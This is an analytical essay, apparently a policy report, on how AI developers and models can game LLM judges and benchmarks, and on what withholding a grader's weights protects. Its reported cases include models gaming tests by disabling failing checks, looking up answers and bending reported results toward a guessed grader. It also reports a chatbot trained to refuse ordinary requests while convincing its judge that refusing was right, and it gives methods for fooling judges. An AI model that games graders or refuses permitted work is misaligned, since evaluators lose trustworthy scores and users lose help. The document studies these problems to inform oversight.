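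Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, tested what would happen if every team had used the LLM judge Umbrela inside its system. They took the submitted lists and moved the passages that Umbrela rated highest to the top. Optimizing against the judge in this way consistently improved the lists, as measured by human grades.

Using Umbrela within the systems being ranked also made it unreliable as a test of them. Clarke and Dietz compared Umbrela's ranking of the systems with the human graders' ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For the top 60 systems, tau fell from 0.84 to 0.63 once the systems used Umbrela. For the top five it was −0.40, which means the two rankings ordered seven of the ten possible pairs differently. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 from Umbrela,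 but between 0.68 and 0.72 from people.

One team entered a system it had built to exploit automatic grading. The system used GPT-4o with a published grading prompt to choose its passages, and it ranked 5th when Umbrela graded the entries but 28th when people did.

This study's encouraging result is limited evidence. People graded only 27 queries, and the order of the top five systems could easily be partly luck. The optimization was also mild, because the systems could only reorder passages they had already found. A chatbot being trained can write new text, which gives it many more ways to find a grader's mistakes.

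*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Crucible, a system that writes reports with citations. The judge, AutoArgue, uses the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B to check each sentence. Crucible used the same model and AutoArgue's prompts to discard sentences that would fail, which is close to what a developer could do with a published grader. This raised its score for supported citations by 18% to 20%. When the researchers also gave Crucible the answer key, a list of facts that the report should contain, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. However, the answer key is test content, which an evaluator can withhold when publishing a grader.

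The human evidence on Crucible is more limited. The researchers compared two of its reports on one topic, an ordinary version and one written with the prompts and the answer key, and couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts. One of them found the citations in the optimized version more trustworthy. In the 2025 round of TREC, filtering raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the versions they entered ended up between 0.97 and 0.99. In a related TREC task, where people checked the citations, their methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they varied much more between methods when people checked the citations than when the automatic judge did.

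In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz accepts that the improvements are real and recommends using judges inside search systems, but she objects to letting the same kind of judge also decide which system is best. She proposes collecting fresh human judgements on current systems in every round of testing, because developers can build almost any automatic safeguard, including a panel of several judges, into the systems themselves.

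### How much optimization is harmless

Light optimization against a reasonably good grader probably improves answers for users. In both selection examples above, choosing among about a dozen answers was far better than taking one at random, even when the top 1% of answers were tricks. Choosing among hundreds or thousands may still help, depending on how accurate the grader is on the answers it scores highest. Long training runs against a fixed grader are the most dangerous, because they can change a model much more than selection can. None of this applies when the grader's accuracy is close to chance, as it was for some public safety graders on answers produced under attack.

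The score can stop being accurate well before quality starts to fall. The filter described earlier made a chatbot much safer but also hid its remaining violations, giving it a perfect score. Suppose the developer has the chatbot try again until an answer passes, instead of substituting refusals. With the same numbers, 90.5% of first attempts pass. If every question is equally likely to cause a violation, the retries shift the chatbot's answers by a KL divergence of only $-\ln(0.905) \approx 0.1$ nats, far less than best of 16 does. A regulator therefore can't take the absence of over-optimization as evidence that the score is right.

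A developer that looks only at the grader's score can't tell when true quality has peaked, because the score keeps rising afterward. In the OpenAI experiments, the score eventually rose roughly in proportion to $d$ while true quality fell. On the illustrative training curve, a model at $d = 8.96$ is no better than one at $d = 1.18$, but if the score is proportional to $d$, the first model's score is 7.6 times as high. The developer can measure $d$ on its own model, but it can't locate the peak without $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and estimating those requires some measure of true quality. The method that Khalaf and colleagues propose for stopping at the peak also requires such a measure.

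The developer can pay people to grade common qualities such as helpfulness. If the share of answers people like has fallen from 60% to 55%, a thousand human grades for each version of the model will probably detect the drop. Rare failures are much harder to measure. If the violation rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.2%, people would have to read 12,000 answers from each version to find about 12 violations in one and 24 in the other, a difference barely large enough to rule out luck. A developer that cares about safety might pay for that, but one that only wants a licence has no reason to, because its official score is still rising.

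## How much the weights add to what queries already give

A developer can over-optimize against a grader without having its weights, because reinforcement learning only requires the grader's scores. If developers can game closed graders about as easily as open ones, an evaluator that withholds the weights gives up the benefits of publication for little extra protection against gaming.

A developer who has the weights gets several kinds of access at once, including gradients, the grader's written reasoning and unlimited private use. An evaluator running a query service can offer some of these and refuse others, so it needs to know which ones help developers most.

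### Small models that fooled a large judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating what the weights add from what queries already give. The researchers, from Meta and Yale, used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Its scores, from 0 to 9, gave them about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained three small chatbots against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the chatbots' answers to 1,000 new questions.

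In the hypothetical licensing test, the gold judge would be the official grader and the smaller judge would be a copy the developer made for practice.

Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and every chatbot trained against one of these judges over-optimized. Most eventually got the top score from the judge they trained on, but their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell, as in OpenAI's earlier experiments with reward models. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty on KL divergence prevented it.

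Other judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. They were trained by distillation to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. Chatbots trained against the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions kept getting better scores from the gold judge. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster.

When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that the chatbot based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a 350-word essay, and to persuade the judge that refusing was correct. It did this consistently in the 100 or so answers they checked by hand. The gold judge's instructions already told it to give very low scores to answers designed to manipulate it. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but the judge still gave these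 refusals high scores.

### What the judge's reasoning gave away

Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges on the gold judge's scores without showing them its reasoning. The table compares these with the other judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Smaller judge | Learned from the gold judge's | Agreement with the gold judge | Chatbots ended with high gold scores? |
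|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | scores | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning | scores, plus a rubric for each question | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning | scores | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasoning | scores | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning | scores and reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning | scores and reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

Agreement on ordinary answers barely predicts the result in the last column. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but only the one that had seen the gold judge's reasoning led a chatbot to a trick that worked on the gold judge. Rubrics written by the gold judge raised agreement but weren't enough to produce such a trick.

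The amount of reasoning seems to matter too. When Liu and colleagues had the gold judge reason only briefly, chatbots trained against the resulting 8-billion-parameter judge over-optimized badly. A medium amount of reasoning gave better results, but on average they were worse than with full reasoning.

So inner access mattered here, but it was access to the judge's reasoning text rather than its weights. An evaluator with a query service can return a score and withhold the reasoning, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the grader and read everything it writes. This result is the best evidence that withholding a grader's weights protects it, provided the evaluator also withholds the reasoning. Graders that return a written justification with every verdict, like the transcript-reviewing tool that NIST described, may give away some of the same information.

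It is still only one experiment. A developer with more labels or a longer training run might have succeeded with the scores alone.

### Tricks that carry over to closed judges

The same study contains the best evidence against relying on secrecy. Liu and colleagues tested their Llama chatbot on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark described earlier, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1's weights are secret, and the researchers hadn't trained the chatbot against it. On creative writing, the chatbot scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and below OpenAI's o3. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, a much larger model based on Llama 3.1, scored 36.4%.

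The chatbot scored lower, 39.1%, on the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly programming and mathematics. Nemotron scored only 8.2% on them, so even 39.1% is probably inflated. A second Llama chatbot, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again by misleading the judge.

Keeping GPT-4.1's weights secret didn't protect it, but another closed judge might not have failed. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the gold judge, so the two models may share training data and weaknesses. The other two chatbots, which were based on Qwen models, scored lower on the benchmark than the one based on Llama.

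There is some evidence that tricks also carry over between companies' models. In an experiment described in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics using a judge without an answer key. The judge accepted more of the models' answers after training, but no more of them were correct, and judges from other model families also accepted the errors.

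*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) had reported this kind of transfer in much weaker judges. The researchers searched for short phrases that would raise the score of any text, using a 3-billion-parameter Google model as a stand-in for the real judge. Adding four words raised the stand-in's average score for overall dialogue quality from 2.93 to 4.63 out of 5. They tried the phrases on Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5. Phrases meant to raise the score for how well a reply continued a conversation worked on nearly all of them. Phrases meant to raise the score for overall quality worked less well on the more powerful judges, and results on summaries were mixed.

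Longer phrases did worse than shorter ones on GPT-3.5, possibly because they were fitted too closely to the stand-in. This is mildly encouraging for an evaluator that publishes a practice grader and keeps the official one secret, since the attacks optimized hardest against the practice grader may not transfer best to the official one.

Comparing two answers was also much safer than scoring one. When the stand-in judge compared pairs, the added words raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. This protection can fail against a model trained to beat it, as it did with Liu and colleagues' second chatbot.

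Some attacks don't need a stand-in for the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a testing system called RobustJudge and uses it to compare 15 attacks. Eight were fixed changes to an answer that required no feedback from any judge, and seven used optimization. The main comparison used deliberately poor translations and four judges.

A fixed template that combined several known tricks ranked first for all four judges on all three measures of success. It succeeded 94.6% of the time when judges scored one answer at a time, though this uses a lenient definition of success that counts any rise in the score, however small, that a separate measure of quality doesn't explain. When judges compared a poor translation with a good reference translation, they failed to choose the reference 51.1% of the time.

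Keeping the weights secret can't do much to stop a trick that works without any knowledge of the grader. Such tricks don't always work, though. Li and colleagues tried several on a closed judging service run by Alibaba, and the score of the answer they examined changed only slightly. They couldn't tell whether Alibaba was filtering the input or the judge was harder to fool.

### Searching with a few thousand queries

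A developer that can query a closed judge can look for tricks that work on that particular judge. In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested an extreme case in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. They built "null models", which return the same irrelevant text whatever the question, and submitted them to three popular benchmarks that used GPT-4 as the judge.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, a null model won 86.5% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. The best verified real model at the time won 57.5%. Null models also scored 83.0 out of 100 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues didn't use the benchmarks' questions in their search, so keeping the questions secret wouldn't have prevented this.

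The first version of the text, written by hand with the benchmark's published grader prompt in view, had a win rate of 76.8% on AlpacaEval. A search that made random changes, guided by GPT-4's responses, raised this to 86.5%. The search ran for 384 steps with 10 practice questions, which is 3,840 verdicts if each step needed one verdict per question, or twice that if both orders of the answers were scored. The search for MT-Bench needed about 256 verdicts.

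They then tried the method on open Llama 3 judges. The handwritten text won only 2.9% of comparisons judged by the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4% of those judged by the 70-billion-parameter one. After a much longer search, with 8 questions and 8,192 steps, the null models won about 95% with both judges. The researchers had these judges' weights but still used random search, which needs no gradients. The weights helped by letting them run about 65,000 verdicts, or possibly twice as many, on their own machines.

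Hiding the grader prompt's exact wording barely helped. Zheng and colleagues ran the search on four paraphrases of AlpacaEval's prompt, then tested the result on the official prompt with the smaller Llama judge. The null model won 92.1%, compared with 95.4% when they searched on the official prompt.

GPT-4 is now an old judge, and anyone who read a null model's answers would reject the model immediately. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that is harder to notice, on newer judges. A program rewrites a good answer in different styles while trying to keep its meaning, and learns which changes raise a particular judge's scores. It was limited to 25 interactions and received only the scores.

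The program raised the scores of more than 65% of answers, typically by 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale. Both closed judges (OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) and all three open ones were vulnerable. Each judge had its own pattern of weaknesses, and tricks learned on one didn't readily work on another. This supports keeping a grader secret more than the transfer results above do, at least for subtle changes of style. In the licensing test, the developer also wouldn't have the questions in advance or the official grader's scores, so it couldn't search separately for the best version of each official answer. It would have to teach its chatbot a style that works in general.

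The same kind of search also works on reward models. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to find high-scoring nonsense from the reward model's score alone.

### How many calls it takes

A developer can game a closed judge by querying it, but the evaluator can see the queries. How much that helps depends on how many queries the developer needs.

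Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024 and eight answers to each question. If the batch size counts answers, the full run needed

$$1{,}200 \times 1{,}024 \approx 1.23 \text{ million}$$

verdicts. If it counts questions, the run needed eight times as many, about 9.83 million. The paper doesn't specify which, but the second is more likely. According to the documentation of verl, the software library that they used, each round produces the batch size times the number of answers per question. The guide to a related library, nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, also defines the batch size as a number of questions.

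On the higher count, the judge gave about 23 verdicts a second over the five-day run. A company could afford to do this with a query service. At the $0.47 per thousand verdicts that Lushtaku and colleagues reported for a closed Gemini judge, the run would cost about $4,600. But the run would be very hard to hide, because it needs roughly 800 verdicts for every prompt in AILuminate's official set of 12,000.

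However, Liu and colleagues sent these calls to their own small judge and needed the gold judge only to supply about 164,000 training examples. A developer that copied an official grader in this way could do the rest of the work in private.

Training directly against a grader can also take far fewer than a million calls if the developer already knows a weakness. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with a judge as the only source of reward. Each run used 76,800 answers. They wanted to predict which of 14 known tricks the model would exploit first, and found that the best guide was a trick's "exposure", the number of rewards it can expect to earn at each step:

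$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}.$$

$N$ is the number of answers per step (256 in their runs), $p$ is how often the model produces the trick before training, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited a trick, the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. It had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by then.

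Suppose a model produces a trick in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The trick would then be rewarded about 3.1 times per step and would reach 500 rewards in about 163 steps, or 42,000 calls. In practice it would take fewer, because training makes the trick more common.

The original model used these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and none became common in the three control runs. Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in the model's earlier training data, and even then the model exploited them only on hard problems. A short training run by an honest developer is therefore unlikely to find these particular flaws, but a developer that deliberately plants a trick might need only tens of thousands of calls.

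The table shows how long each approach would take if an evaluator limited developers to 10,000 calls a day.

| What the developer does | Calls to the official grader | Days at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for a constant answer, as Zheng and colleagues did for AlpacaEval | 3,840 to 7,680 | Less than 1 |
| Trains with a planted trick, as in one run by Lyu and colleagues | 76,800 | 8 |
| Collects labels for a copy, as Liu and colleagues did | about 164,000 | 16 |
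| Trains directly for 1,200 steps, on the higher count | 9.83 million | 983 |

A limit of this kind would stop long training runs against the official grader, but not a short search or the collection of enough labels to make a copy. An evaluator would need to check the content of queries as well as their number, because thousands of small variations on the same answer are suspicious even when the total is modest. The evaluator could also make copying harder by returning only the grader's score, without its reasoning. The copies that Liu and colleagues trained without the gold judge's reasoning agreed with it well, but chatbots trained against those copies didn't get high scores from the gold judge.

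Publishing the weights removes all of these controls. An evaluator that offers no queries before the official test has even more control, though honest developers then need some other way to practise.

### What gradients add

So far, gradients look less useful to a developer than one might expect.

Text is made of separate words, so a developer can't move an answer slightly in the direction a gradient indicates. It has to swap one word for another, and the score may not change as predicted. Raina and colleagues tried a well-known gradient method on their stand-in judge and found it less effective than a simple word-by-word search. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also found that gradients had limited value compared with broad random search when attacking AI agents.

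In RobustJudge, the best optimized attack used only a judge's responses. The attacks that relied on a model's internals transferred poorly. On average, they changed the score less than they changed the separate measure of quality, so they produced no net manipulation. But Li and colleagues often ran these attacks on a different model from the target judge, and gave each attack a fixed budget. The result shows that one model's gradients are a poor guide to attacking another, but it doesn't show that a grader's own gradients are useless for attacking it.

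Optimizing directly against a grader can also produce tricks that work only on the problems used to find them, which don't help a developer facing secret questions. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested graders that score each step of a mathematical solution. Researchers optimized extra text to raise the scores of eight solutions, then added it to solutions of eight new problems. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader, the gains disappeared on the new problems, though eight is a very small sample.

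Better methods could change these results. For now, the main advantages of having the weights seem to be unlimited private use and access to everything the grader writes. The weights also let a developer filter its chatbot's answers with an exact copy of the grader, as in the earlier example.

### Access levels compared

| Access to the official grader | What it lets a developer do | Evidence | What the evaluator can detect |
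|---|---|---|---|
| None | Use known tricks, or practise on a similar public grader | A fixed template ranked first of 15 attacks (Li and colleagues). A chatbot scored 89.6% under a closed judge it hadn't trained against (Liu and colleagues). | Only strange answers in the official test |
| Final score for a whole model | Choose the best of several finished models | None of these experiments tests it | The number of models submitted |
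| Scores for single answers | Search for better-scoring wording, train against the grader, or train a copy | 25 interactions raised more than 65% of scores (Yang and colleagues). Training on the score alone found high-scoring nonsense (*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*). | The number and pattern of queries |
| Scores with probabilities or reasoning | Search with finer feedback, or make a more useful copy | Copies trained on the judge's reasoning led to a trick that fooled it; copies trained on scores alone didn't (Liu and colleagues) | The queries, but nothing the developer does with its copy |
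| Weights | All of the above without limits, plus gradients and an exact filter | A long private search beat two open judges about 95% of the time (Zheng and colleagues). One grader's inflated scores didn't carry over to new problems (*Reward Under Attack*). | Only strange answers in the official test |

None of these studies directly measures what the weights add. Measuring that would require an experiment in which several teams with equal budgets try to raise their scores on the same grader. One team would get only its scores, another would also get the grader's reasoning, and a third would get the weights. A fourth would have no access to the grader and would practise on a similar public one. At the end, each team would answer new questions, and people would check whether the answers had improved and not only the scores.

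The budget would have to cover both computing power and calls to the grader. With equal numbers of calls, the experiment would show whether gradients and other internal information help. But a developer with the weights faces no limit on calls, so the researchers should repeat the experiment without that limit for the third team only. If the third team did much better only in the second version, an evaluator could get most of the protection of a secret grader by limiting calls. If the fourth team did nearly as well as the others, withholding the weights would protect very little.

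## Whether developers optimize against public tests

The experiments so far show that a determined developer could game a grader, but not whether companies do. A company that games a safety test still has to sell its product to people who may notice that the product is bad, and many of its engineers would rather not cheat.

Developers have a motive to optimize against public tests. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* (Reiter) adds that a high position brings in real money, especially from investors. The motive would be stronger if a licence to sell the product depended on the score.

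Developers' conduct is harder to establish, because a score can be too high for several reasons. A developer may deliberately tune a model to the test, or try many versions and report only the best result. Test answers may get into the training data by accident. The model may also find a loophole during the test that its developer didn't know about. Only deliberate tuning is clearly gaming by the developer, and it is the hardest to prove from outside the company.

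### Picking the best of 27

The best-known accusation concerns Chatbot Arena, the site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected about 5,800 of its battles between January and March 2025 and counted the unreleased models taking part. Meta had 27 in March alone, just before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 over the three months. Counting the site's separate leaderboard for vision models, Meta had 43. Companies could test these variants privately and publish the score of only the one they released. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the site.)

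Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. Suppose 27 variants have the same true score $\mu$, and their measured scores differ only by normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so

$$E[\text{best score}] \approx \mu + 2.0\,\sigma.$$

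The multiplier grows slowly. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

Picking the best variant inflates its score less when each variant has more votes. On the Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning a battle. For a model that wins half its battles, with no ties, the standard error $\sigma$ of its score is therefore about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes. After 3,000 votes, $\sigma$ is 6.3 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants scores about 13 points too high on average.

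LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar estimate, a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, compared with 14 from the rough formula. Singh and colleagues had simulated a much bigger gain, though they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the size of the simulated gain depends almost entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. That looks right, because a gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than voting noise can produce after thousands of votes.

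Variants can also differ in ways that voters notice. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending the leaderboard, argues that the simulation confuses these real differences with noise, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 6.3. The best of 27 variants then scores about 33 points above the average, and about 28 of those points are real. But those 28 points reflect only voters' preference for that variant, which they may prefer because it flatters them.

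Singh and colleagues also tried the tactic themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked in between. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap. Each score has a margin of about 21 points either way, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But a company that can keep the higher score still benefits from that noise. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

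The error due to luck shrinks as new votes come in. If the chosen variant has 3,000 old votes and collects 2,000 new ones, the error falls from 13 points to about 8. LMArena said that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the error immediately.

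The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any company may submit as many variants as the site can handle, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some companies knew they could submit several. In an early reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. The programmer Simon Willison found the reply disappointing and pointed out that this policy lets a company hide its other scores.

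Meta selected from 27 variants, which is a large number, but luck alone would have had a fairly small effect on the score. This doesn't show that Meta set out to mislead anyone, since a company choosing a final version has good reasons to ask users which they prefer.

### The closest thing to an admission

More damaging evidence about Llama 4 comes from the Arena, where its Maverick model reached second place in early April 2025. Users were surprised because they found it worse than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report from the time.

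Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). He added that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results" (Slashdot, *'Results Were Fudged'*).

LeCun's account is the best evidence that a major developer deliberately gamed public tests. He was leaving after a falling-out and hadn't led the Llama 4 team, so it isn't quite a confession, but it fits what users had already noticed. A licensing regulator could easily block the trick he describes by testing the same version that the company sells.

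### Answers that leaked into training data

SWE-bench Verified is a more ambiguous case. A model gets a description of a real bug from an open-source project and has to fix the code. The fix counts as correct if it passes automatic tests that the model doesn't see. OpenAI published this 500-problem version of SWE-bench in August 2024, and companies soon used it to advertise new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

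OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of the benchmark's answers had leaked and many of its tests were wrong.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about test problems to find details they could know only from training. It questioned GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for at least some problems. Given only one problem's ID number, Gemini gave the correct change and the lines where it belonged. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them while asking questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for this.

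OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem didn't mention, such as a function named `get_annotation`. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the problem didn't describe. These were the hardest problems in the benchmark, so the rate for all 500 is probably lower.

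The two faults make each other worse. A programmer who fixes the bug but gives the function a different name fails, while a model that has memorized the original fix passes. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's later release notes. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the problem hadn't clearly asked for it.

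OpenAI doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately training on the benchmark. The benchmark's tasks come from popular public code that developers train on anyway, so the contamination could have happened by accident. Reiter, however, suspects OpenAI of designing SWE-bench Verified to suit its own models. He also cites a researcher who got much lower scores for OpenAI's o1 than OpenAI had reported. But he concedes that the changes to the benchmark fixed real problems, and that OpenAI might be able to justify its test setup.

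OpenAI and Anthropic kept advertising their scores after learning about the leaks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 both carried footnotes about memorization on tests of this kind. Advertising a score with such a footnote isn't cheating, but it suggests that a developer won't give up a flattering number just because it has reasons to doubt it.

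OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those problems were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

### Cheating by the model itself

A model can also exploit a test without anyone at the company wanting it to. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST searched the records of its past tests for examples, using the transcript-reviewing tool described earlier. CAISI counts any solution that defeats the evaluator's purpose as cheating, even if the model broke no explicit rule.

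On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved puzzles by finding the answer online three times, and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 problems with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. In one case it disabled the check that was failing. On CVE-Bench, models had to attack a server through a particular security flaw. GPT-4o was supposed to send a request to trap the server in an endless loop, but it instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted that.

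CAISI describes successful cheating as relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. Cheating on five of 498 problems would raise a score by only one percentage point. CAISI's tool may have missed some cases, and the models it examined date from 2025 or earlier. Other evaluators found larger effects. According to NIST, Scale AI found that scores fell by about 15% when it blocked models from a website hosting many test answers.

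The CVE-Bench result matters most for the licensing test. CAISI used a private version of the benchmark that included unpublished tasks, and several models still found loopholes during the evaluation. Withholding a grader's weights wouldn't prevent this, because a model can look for weaknesses without being asked, even if its developer never studied the grader or wanted to beat it.

A dispute in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell this behaviour from deliberate tuning. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with excellent coding scores. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that in about 61% of 2,544 attempts at biology tasks, the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader, a reference solution or how the test was made. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10% to 14% for the GPT-5.6 models and zero for Grok 4.5.

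LatchBio then removed every reference to testing from one set of tasks. Evaluation still came up in 29% of Kimi K3's attempts, compared with 26% when the instructions mentioned testing. The model's guesses about the intended answer sometimes changed the answer it gave. In one task, it calculated 17.49 but considered reporting 17.45 because the lower number fit the answer it thought the test's designer had in mind.

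LatchBio found these percentages with a keyword search and treats them as minimum figures. A model may consider the grader without mentioning it, and the search would miss that. But the search also counted phrases such as "reference implementation" and "canonical solution", which can come up in honest technical work, so some matches may be innocent. Attempts that mentioned evaluation tended to score lower, so doing so wasn't a successful way to game LatchBio's tests.

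The analysis suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a great many graded tasks, as most leading developers now do, but it doesn't show that Moonshot used the graders from any public benchmark. Moonshot doesn't seem to have answered LatchBio directly. On July 21 one of its executives, Huang Zhenxin, responded to a different accusation, that the company had made K3 by distilling existing models. He denied it and credited K3's performance to a new architecture, according to Li (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*.

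### Tests that survived years of reuse

There is good evidence that a public test can stay reliable through years of reuse. For *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could submit repeatedly and see their score on one part of the test data, while a separate part decided the final ranking. If entrants had been fitting their models to the first part, their scores should have dropped on the second, but the researchers found little sign of a substantial drop.

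Kaggle entrants had a reason not to overfit, though, because only the hidden data counted towards the prize. Academic work on image recognition is a better comparison, because researchers had competed for most of a decade on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, with no hidden final test. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could.

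Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that this was probably because the new photographs were a little harder, rather than because the models had overfit to the old ones. Models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one, by a slightly larger margin. If the leading models had owed their position to quirks of the old photographs, they should have lost more accuracy than the others.

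Statistics explain much of this resilience. The old ImageNet test set has 50,000 photographs. For a model with 75% accuracy, the random error in its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.19 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Someone who tried 1,000 equally good models and kept the one with the highest score would gain only about 0.6 points. Luck in which photographs the test includes averages out over a big test, so gaining much from it takes an enormous number of attempts.

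A grader's mistakes don't average out as a test gets longer. If a safety classifier always accepts harmful advice written as a poem, it will do so whether the test has 500 questions or 50,000, and a developer that trains against the classifier can teach its chatbot to give harmful advice in poems.

The developer also learns much more from a grader used as a reward than from a test score. A Kaggle entrant gets one score for a whole set of predictions. In the training run by Liu and colleagues described earlier, the grader probably gave close to ten million verdicts, which the algorithm used to change the model. So the Kaggle and ImageNet results are reassuring about developers who submit finished models and look at the final scores, but offer little reassurance about developers who train on the grader.

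### Training for the test task

Some preparation for benchmarks falls between cheating and real progress. A developer that knows a benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, for example, can train its model on many multiple-choice questions without using any from the benchmark itself. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) and don't regard it as misconduct.

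Preparing models for public tests makes comparisons between them misleading. Newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When researchers trained all the models on the same practice material for each test and scored them again, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Much of their lead had apparently come from better preparation for these kinds of test.

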